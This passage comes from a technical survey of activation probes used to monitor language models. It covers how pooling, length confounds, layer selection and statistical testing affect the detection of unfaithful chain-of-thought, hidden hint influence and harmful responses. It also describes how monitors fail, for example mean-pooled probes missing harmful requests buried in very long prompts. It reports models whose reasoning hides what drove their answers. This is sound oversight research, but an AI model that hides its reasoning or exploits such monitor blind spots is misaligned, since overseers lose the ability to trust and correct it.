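Real tokens are not independent. For example, all the activations in a chain of thought about algebra may share features that raise or lower every score together. If each token's noise has variance σ² and any two tokens' noise has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean over T tokens is σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T instead of σ²/T. This variance approaches ρσ² as T grows, so beyond some point adding tokens hardly reduces the noise but still dilutes the signal.

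Even a mild correlation of ρ = 0.1 lowers the AUROC of the mean in the five-token example from 0.86 to 0.63 at 100 tokens, and from 0.68 to 0.53 at 500. The AUROC of the maximum stays above 0.97 at 100 tokens, because a shared offset is small compared with a shift of 3σ.

Correlation can also help if the informative tokens are adjacent. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the scores in every window of 40 consecutive tokens and took the highest average. If the five shifted tokens formed one phrase, a window of exactly five would keep the whole shift of 3σ while reducing independent noise to 0.45σ. However, researchers rarely know the right window length in advance.

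The length of a text can also affect its pooled score. Suppose that unfaithful chains of thought have 500 tokens, faithful ones have 100, and every token's score is independent noise from the same distribution. If we compare one chain of each kind, the highest of the 600 scores is equally likely to fall on any token, so it falls in the unfaithful chain with probability 500/600. A maximum-pooled probe would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83 only because unfaithful chains are longer.

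Other pooling rules also let text length affect the score, but less obviously. If scores drift upwards as a text goes on, longer texts will have higher mean and last-token scores. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which uses activations to predict when a model settles on an answer, pools over a window of recent sentences, because pooling over everything written so far would mix early and late steps and bias the probe by position.

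Length can distort training too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that are identical up to a final "Yes" or "No". Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the two texts differ only in their last activation. Mean pooling therefore only divides that difference by the number of tokens, which shrinks the differences from long claims relative to those from short ones. Measurements on 5,030 items matched this prediction almost exactly.

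Researchers can guard against this by matching lengths. For *PoolBench*, a benchmark of pooling rules, Agarwal cut most passages to between 300 and 500 tokens. Agarwal also made some negative examples by rewriting positive ones, keeping the lengths in each pair within 25 tokens of each other. For chains of thought that can't be matched, researchers can use a classifier trained only on the number of tokens as a baseline, which takes little compute.

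### When prediction becomes detection

A pre-generation probe can use only information from the prompt. A probe that pools over the written reasoning can also use what the model wrote, so it may be detecting something already visible in the text rather than predicting what the model will do.

This matters most for labels that depend on whether the model acknowledges a hint. A sentence such as "the metadata marks B as correct" practically states the label. With maximum pooling, a probe can detect that sentence from one high-scoring token, and a keyword search would find it without access to activations. A probe that reads only the last token may still rely on such a sentence, because the last activation can contain information about earlier sentences.

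Mirtaheri and Belkin's keyword filter reduces the problem, but it doesn't cover consistency hints, so a probe that pooled over those cases could learn to recognise explicit references to the earlier answer. Including the prompt creates another shortcut, because motivated cases are more common with some kinds of hint than with others. Recognising the kind of hint would therefore be enough to give an AUROC above 0.5.

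Whether a probe predicts or detects depends on its target. Chan and colleagues gave models harmful requests and applied a probe to activations from the reasoning to predict whether the response that followed would be safe. The probe could use the first 20 sentences to predict the safety of a response that came up to 50 sentences later. It is predicting the response, even if it partly detects a plan the model has already written down.

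A text-only classifier helps to separate the two. On one set of harmful requests, Chan and colleagues' linear probe reached an F1 score of 69 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). Using only the text, GPT-4.1-nano reached 52 and a smaller model fine-tuned on the task reached 44. The gap suggests that the activations contained information these monitors could not extract from the text.

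How much a probe outscores a text classifier depends on how good the classifier is. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether maths reasoning would end in a right answer. A probe on the first step scored 0.787, while a classifier based on word frequencies in that step scored 0.590. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text baseline on complete chains of thought. The baseline had eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and scored 0.78 and 0.77 on two models. The probe scored 0.81 on both, so it found little that the text features had missed.

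Probes are most usefully tested on cases where the text misleads. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning did not match the harmfulness of the final response in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and data. In these cases, its probes detected roughly 40% of the harmful responses at a threshold that gave 5% false alarms. An overseer would want a much higher detection rate from a tool meant to make up for unreliable text.

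### Comparisons of pooling rules

Several groups have compared pooling rules, though mostly on targets other than faithfulness. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues and requests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

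The best pooling rules were learned attention, softmax weighting and the mean, which differed little in performance. Attention did best on the development data, softmax did slightly better than the others on the test data, and the mean did best when there were few training examples. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. Taking the maximum nearly matched the best rules on one set of medical dialogues but not in general. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of its tokens, but may depend on specific words in those dialogues.

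Chrabąszcz and colleagues' comparison is closer to reading a chain of thought. They used activations from the prompt and the reasoning of seven models to predict whether the final response would be harmful, and tried four kinds of training data for each model. Across these 28 comparisons, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last token, 0.913 for the mean and 0.925 for the maximum. The last token did worst in all 28. Scores at single tokens were unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, they changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

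Part of this gap comes from the training data, because three of the four kinds were approximations, such as existing messages placed in a template. When the researchers trained on the models' own reasoning and responses, the averages over the seven models were about 0.86, 0.95 and 0.96. Pooling still helped, but by about half as much. The researchers also used small neural networks as probes and took the maximum entry by entry, so the figures don't transfer directly to linear probes.

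The choice between mean and maximum pooling became critical in Kramár and colleagues' work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set every threshold on short prompts, but they also tested the probes on very long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
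|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Learned attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, with more components | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

These results match the dilution example. The mean probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, but a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely moved its average. Taking the maximum caught nearly all the attacks but raised many more false alarms. Learned attention is also a weighted average, so long prompts diluted it too. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources, while the windowed probe did about as well when trained on short prompts.

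Kramár and colleagues studied prompts rather than reasoning, and their prompts were far longer than most chains of thought. But a threshold chosen on short chains of thought could fail in the same way on long ones, and Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) allowed responses of up to 30,000 tokens in *Reasoning Theater*. They also found that pooling greatly improved accuracy when they used probes to track a model's answer through its reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1, a probe that used attention to pool over the tokens so far predicted the final choice among four options with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe on a single token.

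Other comparisons found smaller or inconsistent differences. Agarwal tested 19 pooling rules on three models and 17 properties of ordinary text, such as an academic tone. The best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was wider on properties of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. Changing how the direction was calculated mattered more than pooling, with an effect of about 0.15. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found that the last token was best for identifying text about environmental issues, but the entry-by-entry maximum was best for social issues and corporate governance.

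Comparing rules for choosing or pooling tokens at only one layer could favour whichever rule suits that layer. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which classified the operations a model carries out while reasoning, averages over a passage often separated the classes at earlier layers than single tokens did, probably because averaging reduces noise from individual tokens.

Yuan and colleagues compared token positions in 89 maths chains of thought from Qwen2.5-3B. Their target was whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was faithful.

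| What the probe used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.787 | 0.634 to 0.840 |
| Last step only | 0.754 | not reported |
| Maximum score across steps | 0.800 | 0.696 to 0.883 |
| Mean score across steps | 0.827 | not reported |
| Last token of the complete reasoning | 0.800 | not reported |

The five values span 0.073, but the two reported intervals are each about 0.2 wide, so the order is unsettled. Because every row comes from the same chains of thought, a paired test of the differences could be more precise, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one. They emphasise that the first step gets 98% of the AUROC of the complete reasoning. This is consistent with an early signal, but the interval for the first step extends down to 0.634, so a substantial loss is also possible.

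The choice of problems may matter more than the choice of position. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.953 on a different set of 200 problems, using the same model and a probe at the last token of the complete reasoning. That is 0.153 higher than in the table, or twice the difference between the best and worst positions.

### What step-level scores can localise

Scores for individual tokens or steps may help an overseer find where the reasoning went wrong, which a single score for the whole text can't do. For a linear probe with mean pooling over T tokens, the final score is exactly the sum of each token's contribution, sₜ/T, where sₜ is the probe's score for token t. The tokens that contribute most aren't necessarily where the problem is, because each activation can contain information from earlier tokens. A high score may therefore appear well after the step that caused it.

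Token scores are good for finding a probe's mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. Removing the word "emergency" changed the classification, which confirmed that the probe depended on that word.

Averages over many chains of thought can also show when a signal tends to appear. In Yuan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong reasoning was largest at the first step, at 0.41. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the reasoning went on. A single chain of thought may not follow these averages.

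Finding the decisive step in a single chain of thought is much harder. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on maths problems, using models with four and eight billion parameters. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the decisive step as the first one after which the success rate stayed at or below 10%. They compared several probes with a rule that used only the length of the reasoning and always picked a late step.

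No single probe beat that rule. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the decisive step did not beat it in any of ten runs, though an average of five such probes did under one of two training settings. The only probe tested on the larger model was trained to estimate the chance of success, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs. These probes were non-linear, so they didn't fail because they were limited to weighted sums.

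Subhnil and colleagues also point out a limit on any probe that works while the model is writing. Whether a step is decisive depends partly on what the model writes next, since a later correction could still make the attempt succeed. The activations up to that step may therefore not determine whether it is decisive.

High probe scores on step labels can reflect the position of the steps. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) stopped models after each step and asked for an answer. They labelled every step after the first correct answer as "theater", meaning reasoning that continues once the answer is available. Their attention probe reached AUROCs between 0.924 and 0.991 on four kinds of task. Within any one chain of thought, though, all the positive steps come after all the negative ones, so ranking the steps by position would separate them perfectly without using activations. The probe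 may still detect a real signal, but measuring how much it adds would require comparing it with a baseline that uses only position.

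## Fitting a probe at each layer and scoring it fairly

After pooling, each chain of thought is a single vector at each layer. With n chains of thought and d entries per vector, the data at one layer form a table with n rows and d columns, plus a label for each row. Researchers fit a separate probe to the table from each layer they examine. Several mistakes in fitting or scoring a probe can inflate its reported AUROC.

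### Standardising and reducing the activations

The entries of an activation can differ greatly in scale, so researchers usually standardise them by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, an entry with small values would need a large weight to affect the score, and most fitting methods penalise large weights.

Some researchers then reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Angdembay and colleagues keep 50 directions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) keeps enough to cover 95% of the variance. Both steps are linear, so the final probe still has the form w·h + b when applied to the original activation.

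PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard the signal. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied probes that detect false statements and found that the direction from the average factual activation to the average hallucinated one accounted for less than 3% of the total variance.

### Three ways to fit w and b

The simplest fit is the difference of means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Cox and colleagues use it to decode answers, and *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect unfaithful explanations that models give after answering. The difference of means has nothing to tune, but it ignores correlations between entries of the activation vector.

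Those correlations can matter a lot. Suppose an activation has two entries, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.8. Unfaithfulness raises the first entry by 1 and leaves the second alone. The difference of means is w = (1, 0), which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The second entry is useless by itself, but subtracting part of it cancels some of the noise in the first, so w = (1, −0.8) gives an AUROC of 0.88.

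The general formula for this correction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that no classifier has a higher AUROC than this probe if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. But Σ has more than eight million distinct entries when d is 4,096, and researchers often have only a few hundred examples to estimate them from.

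Ridge regression avoids estimating Σ separately. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where xᵢ is the prepared activation of example i, yᵢ is 1 or 0, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. If X is the table of activations and both X and y have had their means subtracted, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The two expressions are equal, but one requires inverting a d × d matrix and the other an n × n matrix. Mirtaheri and Belkin invert the smaller matrix for their linear probes.

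Logistic regression minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−zᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where zᵢ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. It converts a score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))). Ridge regression penalises a score for overshooting its target of 1 or 0, while logistic regression lets scores run far to the correct side. Many programs ask for C = 1/λ instead of λ, so a small C means a strong penalty.

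Both regressions approach the direction of the difference of means as λ grows. Ridge regression approaches the covariance-corrected direction as λ shrinks, provided there are enough examples. Choosing among the three methods is therefore largely a decision about how far to trust the correlations in the training data.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three models and three datasets:

| Fit | Average AUROC |
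|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Covariance-corrected, with a stabilised estimate of Σ | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |

Their smallest dataset had 4,135 examples. With only a few hundred, the difference of means might be at less of a disadvantage, because it requires estimating far fewer quantities.

### Why perfect training accuracy means nothing

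A linear probe with enough dimensions can separate its training examples under any labels at all. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the counting argument for boundaries that pass through the origin. The constant b acts as one more dimension, so a probe with d weights and a constant can separate

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n points, where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. The points must be in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on.

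For the four corners of a square, n = 4 and d = 2, so the probe can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. If n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and the count is 2ⁿ, so the probe can separate every labelling.

A linear probe on 5,120-dimensional activations can fit any labelling of up to 5,121 examples. If a researcher labelled 200 chains of thought by tossing a coin, some linear probe would classify all 200 correctly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, put the natural capacity of such a classifier at two random examples per adjustable weight. For this probe, that is 10,242 examples, and it can still fit half of all possible labellings of that many.

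Perfect separation of the training data also doesn't determine how a probe will classify a new example. Adding one chain of thought to the 200 makes 201, still far below 5,121, so one probe that fits the training data perfectly will classify the new example as faithful and another will classify it as unfaithful.

Reducing the activations to 50 dimensions removes this problem, since a linear probe could then separate fewer than one in a trillion labellings of 200 examples. But the training score would still be misleading, because an unpenalised least-squares probe fitted to coin-toss labels would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on its training data.

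### Regularisation and held-out data

Many probes can fit the training data, and regularisation, a penalty on large weights, selects one of them. A direction along which the activations barely vary needs a large weight to affect the probe's output, so the penalty reduces the probe's reliance on it. This usually improves predictions on new examples, as it did for Lee and colleagues' logistic regression. The training score is still unreliable, because a mild penalty allows a nearly perfect fit.

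Scoring a probe fairly requires examples that were not used to fit it. Hai and Li illustrate this with 300 simulated examples in 768 dimensions, whose two classes did not differ. The standard estimate put the classes 3.24 standard deviations apart, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. When they estimated the difference separately on two halves of the data and combined the results, the figure fell to 0.50.

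Researchers with few examples usually use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts and score each part with a probe fitted to the other four. They should compute the means, standard deviations and PCA directions from the training parts alone, then apply them to the held-out part. Including the held-out activations in these calculations doesn't use their labels, so the bias is often small. Using all the data to pick the activation entries most correlated with the label is much worse, because it can produce a high score even when the labels are random.

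Choosing the penalty λ also requires separate data. Mirtaheri and Belkin set aside 20% of their training questions for validation, tried five values of λ between 0.001 and 10, and kept the one with the highest validation AUROC. They used the test questions only for the final score.

Repeating cross-validation with new random splits reuses the same data. Di Cicco predicted whether a model would pass each of 444 coding tasks and reported an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 over 50 splits. This interval reflects how precisely the average over splits is known, but it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With 178 passes and 266 failures, that uncertainty is roughly ±0.03 by a standard approximation. When Hai and Li treated five re-splits of one sample as independent, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate had a rate between 22% and 37%.

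### Splitting by question

Examples from the same question must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Mirtaheri and Belkin write one hinted prompt for every option, so a question with four options can produce four examples. If the model follows every hint, three of the examples will be motivated and one aligned. If two motivated examples are in the training data and the third is in the test data, the probe can classify the third correctly just by recognising the question. With thousands of dimensions, it has ample capacity to learn a separate marker for each question.

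Mirtaheri and Belkin draw their training and test questions from separate pools, which contain 3,200 training questions and 800 test questions for three of their four datasets. Hai and Li similarly keep all versions of a sentence in one fold when they differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman". Software that assigns rows to folds at random will not keep related rows together unless the researcher supplies the groups.

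Four versions of one question provide less evidence than four separate questions, so error bars calculated as if every row were independent will be too narrow.

### Choosing a layer without favouring luck

A model with 32 layers gives 32 AUROCs, and the highest is partly due to chance. If there were no signal and each layer's score varied independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the highest of the 32 would average about 0.62. Real layers' scores are correlated, which makes this bias smaller, and it would almost disappear if every layer gave nearly the same score on any given sample.

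Choosing the layer on test data inflates a probe's peak score by an amount that varies between settings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed models of brain-wave recordings in 36 settings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine settings, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output only when the layer was chosen on test data.

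*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found almost no bias from tuning probes of correctness in language models. On Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 when the settings were chosen on data separate from the test data. However, the paper tuned the number of dimensions, so this is weak evidence about the bias from choosing a layer.

Nested cross-validation separates choosing the layer and penalty from scoring the probe. The researcher sets aside test data in an outer split, then runs an inner cross-validation on the remaining data to compare every combination of layer and penalty. The researcher refits the probe with the best combination on all the remaining data, scores it once on the test data, and repeats the process for the other outer splits. The average test score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which may differ between splits.

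Di Cicco's nested score of 0.881 was no lower than the individual layers' ordinary cross-validation scores, which ranged from 0.873 to 0.878. Nested selection had a larger effect on Angdembay and colleagues' smaller samples. On annotated reasoning with wrong answers, it reduced the best-layer AUROC from 0.709 to 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.616 to 0.55 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Another option is to combine predictions from several layers. Lee and colleagues rank the layers by cross-validation within the training data, then average the predictions of the best five. This gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best layer chosen in hindsight and 0.941 for the middle layer. Bhan and colleagues take a majority vote over all layers after the fifth, which gave F1 scores between 61.1% and 74.5% for detecting unfaithful explanations. Mirtaheri and Belkin instead use the last layer for their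 main comparisons, so they don't need to correct for a search over layers.

### A permutation test that includes the search

Researchers can also ask how often a search over layers would do as well if the labels meant nothing. Angdembay and colleagues shuffle the labels, fit probes at every layer and record the highest AUROC, then repeat this B times. The test statistic and p-value are

T = max over layers ℓ of AUROC_ℓ

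p = (1 + number of shuffles with T ≥ T_observed) / (B + 1).

Every layer receives the same shuffled labels in each round, which preserves the correlations between layers. Multiplying the best layer's p-value by the number of layers would ignore these correlations and usually be too strict. The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can't be zero. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

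The shuffling also has to keep each group's labels together. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of brain imaging methods, explains that researchers can't freely swap labels between scans of one person when the scans are correlated over time. They can only treat whole people as interchangeable. Likewise, a researcher with four versions of every question should move each question's labels as a block.

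A high best-layer score can fail a permutation test. The best probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.759 on 163 annotated chains of thought that ended in right answers, but only 26 of those chains were unfaithful. When the labels were shuffled 200 times, roughly 37 of the shuffles did at least as well as the real labels (p = 0.19).

The permutation test that produced the p-value used one projection computed from all the data, and the best layer scored only 0.679 with it. The 0.759 came from fitting the scaler and PCA within each training fold, so the p-value does not apply to that score.

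A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Hai and Li give the variance of an AUROC when scores and labels are unrelated:

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12n₊n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 26 and 137, the standard deviation is 0.062. In Hai and Li's experiments, cross-validation widened it by 20% to 31%, so 0.08 is a reasonable figure here. A score of 0.679 is then 2.2 standard deviations above chance. Luck would produce that in about 1% of cases at one layer chosen in advance, but in about 35% of cases for the best of 32 independent layers. The reported 19% falls in between, as one would expect for correlated layers.

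By the same calculation, the best of 32 independent layers would reach 0.759 by luck only about 2% of the time. The signal may therefore be real, but testing that would require permuting the labels and refitting the projection in each fold.

Because the minority class is small, p = 0.19 is also poor evidence of no signal. Even at a single layer chosen in advance, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a signal only if the true AUROC were about 0.70 or higher. Hai and Li recommend calling such results "underpowered". The corresponding probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had a lower AUROC, 0.701, but p = 0.014, partly because 48 of its 200 examples were unfaithful.

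A small p-value shows only that the labels and activations are related in at least one layer. Checking what the probe has learned requires other controls, such as random-label tasks.

### What a plot of scores by layer shows

Researchers often plot AUROC against depth and highlight the peak. The peak shows where a weighted sum can best extract the property, given the labels, the number of examples and the fitting method, but not where the model computes it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what layer 12 wrote may still be there at layer 20, and the score may peak at layer 20 only because later additions made the property easier to separate.

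The best layer is often uncertain. Di Cicco's scores peaked at layer 30, but only 0.005 separated the best and worst of the eight layers tested. Nested selection chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 outer splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, with the rest spread over the other five layers. Such a small decline after the peak is weak support for Di Cicco's suggestion that the final layers shift towards predicting the next token. The study tested only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, so an earlier layer could have scored higher.

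*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) also found smooth curves. In the models it lists, the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, so broad differences in depth are more credible than exact peaks. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, detection of motivated reasoning improved with depth in all three models, before and after the chain of thought. Lee and colleagues' probes for hallucination did best near the middle, at layers 14 to 18 depending on the model.

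In Llama-3.1-8B, Angdembay and colleagues' probes peaked at layer 9 for reasoning the model had been told to write for a given answer, at layer 17 for answers changed by a hint, and at layer 29 for annotated errors. They warn that these peaks might move if the data were resampled. The differences therefore may not correspond to different stages of a computation. A researcher could check whether the peaks are stable by resampling whole questions many times and reporting how often each layer scores highest.

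An untrained, randomly initialised copy of the model is another useful comparison. In one of the brain-wave settings, an intermediate layer beat the output by 0.202 even when the layer was chosen on validation data. But the untrained copy's curve across layers had the same shape, so the advantage came from the architecture rather than training.

### When a non-linear probe does better

A recursive feature machine, which is a non-linear probe, mostly beat Mirtaheri and Belkin's linear probe. It scores an activation by its similarity to the training activations and learns which directions to weight most in that comparison. After the chain of thought, it did better on Qwen and Gemma, but the linear probe was the better choice for Llama.

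Such a gap can mean the activations contain information that a weighted sum can't extract. A weighted sum could easily miss the distinction between motivated and aligned cases, because that distinction depends on whether the hint matches the answer the model would have given without it. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 if the hint suggests A and −1 if it suggests B, and another entry records the model's own preference in the same way. Aligned cases are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and motivated cases at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

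These are again the opposite corners of a square. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe on these two entries has an AUROC of 0.5, while a non-linear probe that multiplies them can separate the two classes perfectly. The non-linear probe would then be making the comparison itself, and the model might contain no representation that the hint will change its answer. This could explain why the gap is larger before the reasoning begins, but Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on.

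A gap between linear and non-linear probes can also come from how they were fitted. Mirtaheri and Belkin tried 18 combinations of settings for each non-linear probe but only five for each linear one. A different penalty or a better estimate of the correlations might have improved the linear probes. Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression with a strong penalty matched or beat twelve more complicated designs.

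A lack of difference between linear and non-linear probes is also hard to interpret when data are scarce. Angdembay and colleagues found that a small neural network did not improve on their linear probe on annotated errors from Llama-3.1-8B. But 144 examples may have been too few for the network to learn a non-linear pattern even if there was one.

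## Predicting faithfulness before and after the reasoning is written

Researchers who train probes to predict faithfulness have used the label for different targets: whether a hint changed the answer (influence), whether the chain of thought mentions the hint (acknowledgement), and whether the answer depends on the written steps (dependence). These properties can occur separately. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, for example, a hint often changed the answer without the chain of thought mentioning it, yet the answer still depended partly on the written steps. A high score on one target is therefore weak evidence about the others.

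Timing also matters, because a post-generation probe may only detect what an overseer could read in the text.

### Early probes on attention heads

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained an early set of probes for how much an answer depends on the written reasoning. Their label is a faithfulness score that adapts Lanham and colleagues' truncation test to single chains of thought. They gave the model more and more of the written steps and recorded the probability of its final answer each time. The score is the area above the curve of these probabilities. If the probability is 0.2 with no steps, 0.4 with half of them and 1.0 with all of them, the score is 0.5. A probability of 1.0 throughout gives a score of 0.

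As with the original test, a low score may only mean that the model didn't need the steps. GPT-4 answered 90% of the questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and its average faithfulness score was 0.04.

Ley and colleagues trained the probes on the outputs of attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, instead of on the residual stream. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so there were 1,024 probes per dataset. They labelled a chain of thought faithful if its score was above the median, fitted each probe as a logistic regression on four fifths of the questions and validated it on the rest. They describe the inputs as activations for the question, which would make these pre-generation probes, but they don't specify the token position.

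With a median split, guessing is right half the time. Accuracy varied considerably between heads, and the researchers concluded that some heads capture more information about faithful reasoning than others. But chance alone would produce some of that variation. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so at most 163 were available for validation. If all 1,024 probes were no better than guessing and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 63% on average with 163 questions. Editing the highest-scoring heads barely improved faithfulness.

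### Predicting whether a hint will change the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict a hint's influence. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, AQuA, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA. They used three kinds of hint and trained separate probes for each of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and hint, so a probe can't score well just by recognising the dataset or the kind of hint.

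The probes also had more training data than most probes in this field. The training pools contained 12,800 to 16,000 hinted prompts for three of the datasets and 3,200 for ARC-Challenge. All scores come from separate test questions, after keyword filtering for all but the consistency hints.

Before the first token of reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from aligned and resistant ones with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82. Each figure is an average over datasets or kinds of hint, so single combinations may fall outside this range. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, then at a threshold giving 10% false alarms, a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 would detect 23% of the motivated cases, and one with 0.82 would detect about half. That might be enough to choose which questions to rerun without the hint, but not enough to decide whether a particular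 case is motivated.

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes with a monitor that reads text, using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave it the hinted prompt, the complete chain of thought, the final answer and a description of the hint. They prompted it to judge whether the probed model would have chosen a different answer without the hint, and to return a score from 0 to 1. This comparison used only motivated and aligned cases. The range of 0.65 to 0.82 comes from the task that includes resistant cases, so it can't be compared with the monitor's results.

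On the shared task, the pre-generation probes did about as well as the monitor, even though they had no access to the reasoning. The post-generation probes did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of labelled cases, while the monitor had only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, and to match the pre-generation probes it would need only the hinted question as input. If a model usually answers correctly, most aligned cases have a hint towards the right answer and most motivated cases have a hint towards a wrong one. The classifier or the probes could then partly distinguish the two kinds of case by detecting whether the hinted answer is correct. The probes' activations also come from a run with the hint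 in the prompt, whereas Angdembay and colleagues remove the hint before collecting theirs.

### When the hinted option can be recovered

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had suggested. This differs from detecting the hint's influence, because a model can represent a suggestion without following it. At the end of the reasoning, the probes for Qwen and Gemma identified the option more than 86% of the time in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% by chance. Accuracy was high even when the final answer didn't follow the hint. Accuracy was lower for Llama, which may explain why the influence probes had a smaller advantage on that model.

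For Qwen on MMLU with a sycophancy hint, the researchers measured this accuracy throughout the chain of thought. At layer 20, it started at 0.99, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

The high accuracy at the start is unsurprising, because the model has just processed a prompt that states the option. The hint could still matter in the middle, where accuracy is low, because it remains in the prompt and attention heads can retrieve information from it at any later token. It may be absent from the activations only at tokens where the model is working on something else. The rise at the end fits the researchers' account, but it might also occur because the model is about to choose a letter and all the options become relevant again. This curve is also an example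 from one model, one dataset and one kind of hint.

### The non-linear probes behind these results

All of these headline results come from recursive feature machines, not linear probes. The score of an activation x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training activations xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−√((x − xᵢ)ᵀM(x − xᵢ)) / L).

The matrix M determines which directions count when the probe compares two activations, and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The procedure fits the weights αᵢ, calculates the gradient ∇f at every training example and replaces M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. It repeats this ten times. Directions that strongly affect the score therefore count for more in the next round. For a linear probe, the gradient is w everywhere, so M would contain only one direction.

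These probes mostly beat the linear ones, but Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the two only on telling motivated cases from aligned ones. The range of 0.65 to 0.82 therefore has no linear counterpart, and it isn't evidence that a linear probe can predict influence.

### Linear probes for influence and acknowledgement

*Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, an informal write-up from 2026, uses only linear probes and labels influence and acknowledgement separately. Its author warns that it was extremely rushed and that Claude, which helped with it, tends to overstate results. The experiments are still useful because they let readers compare the two targets.

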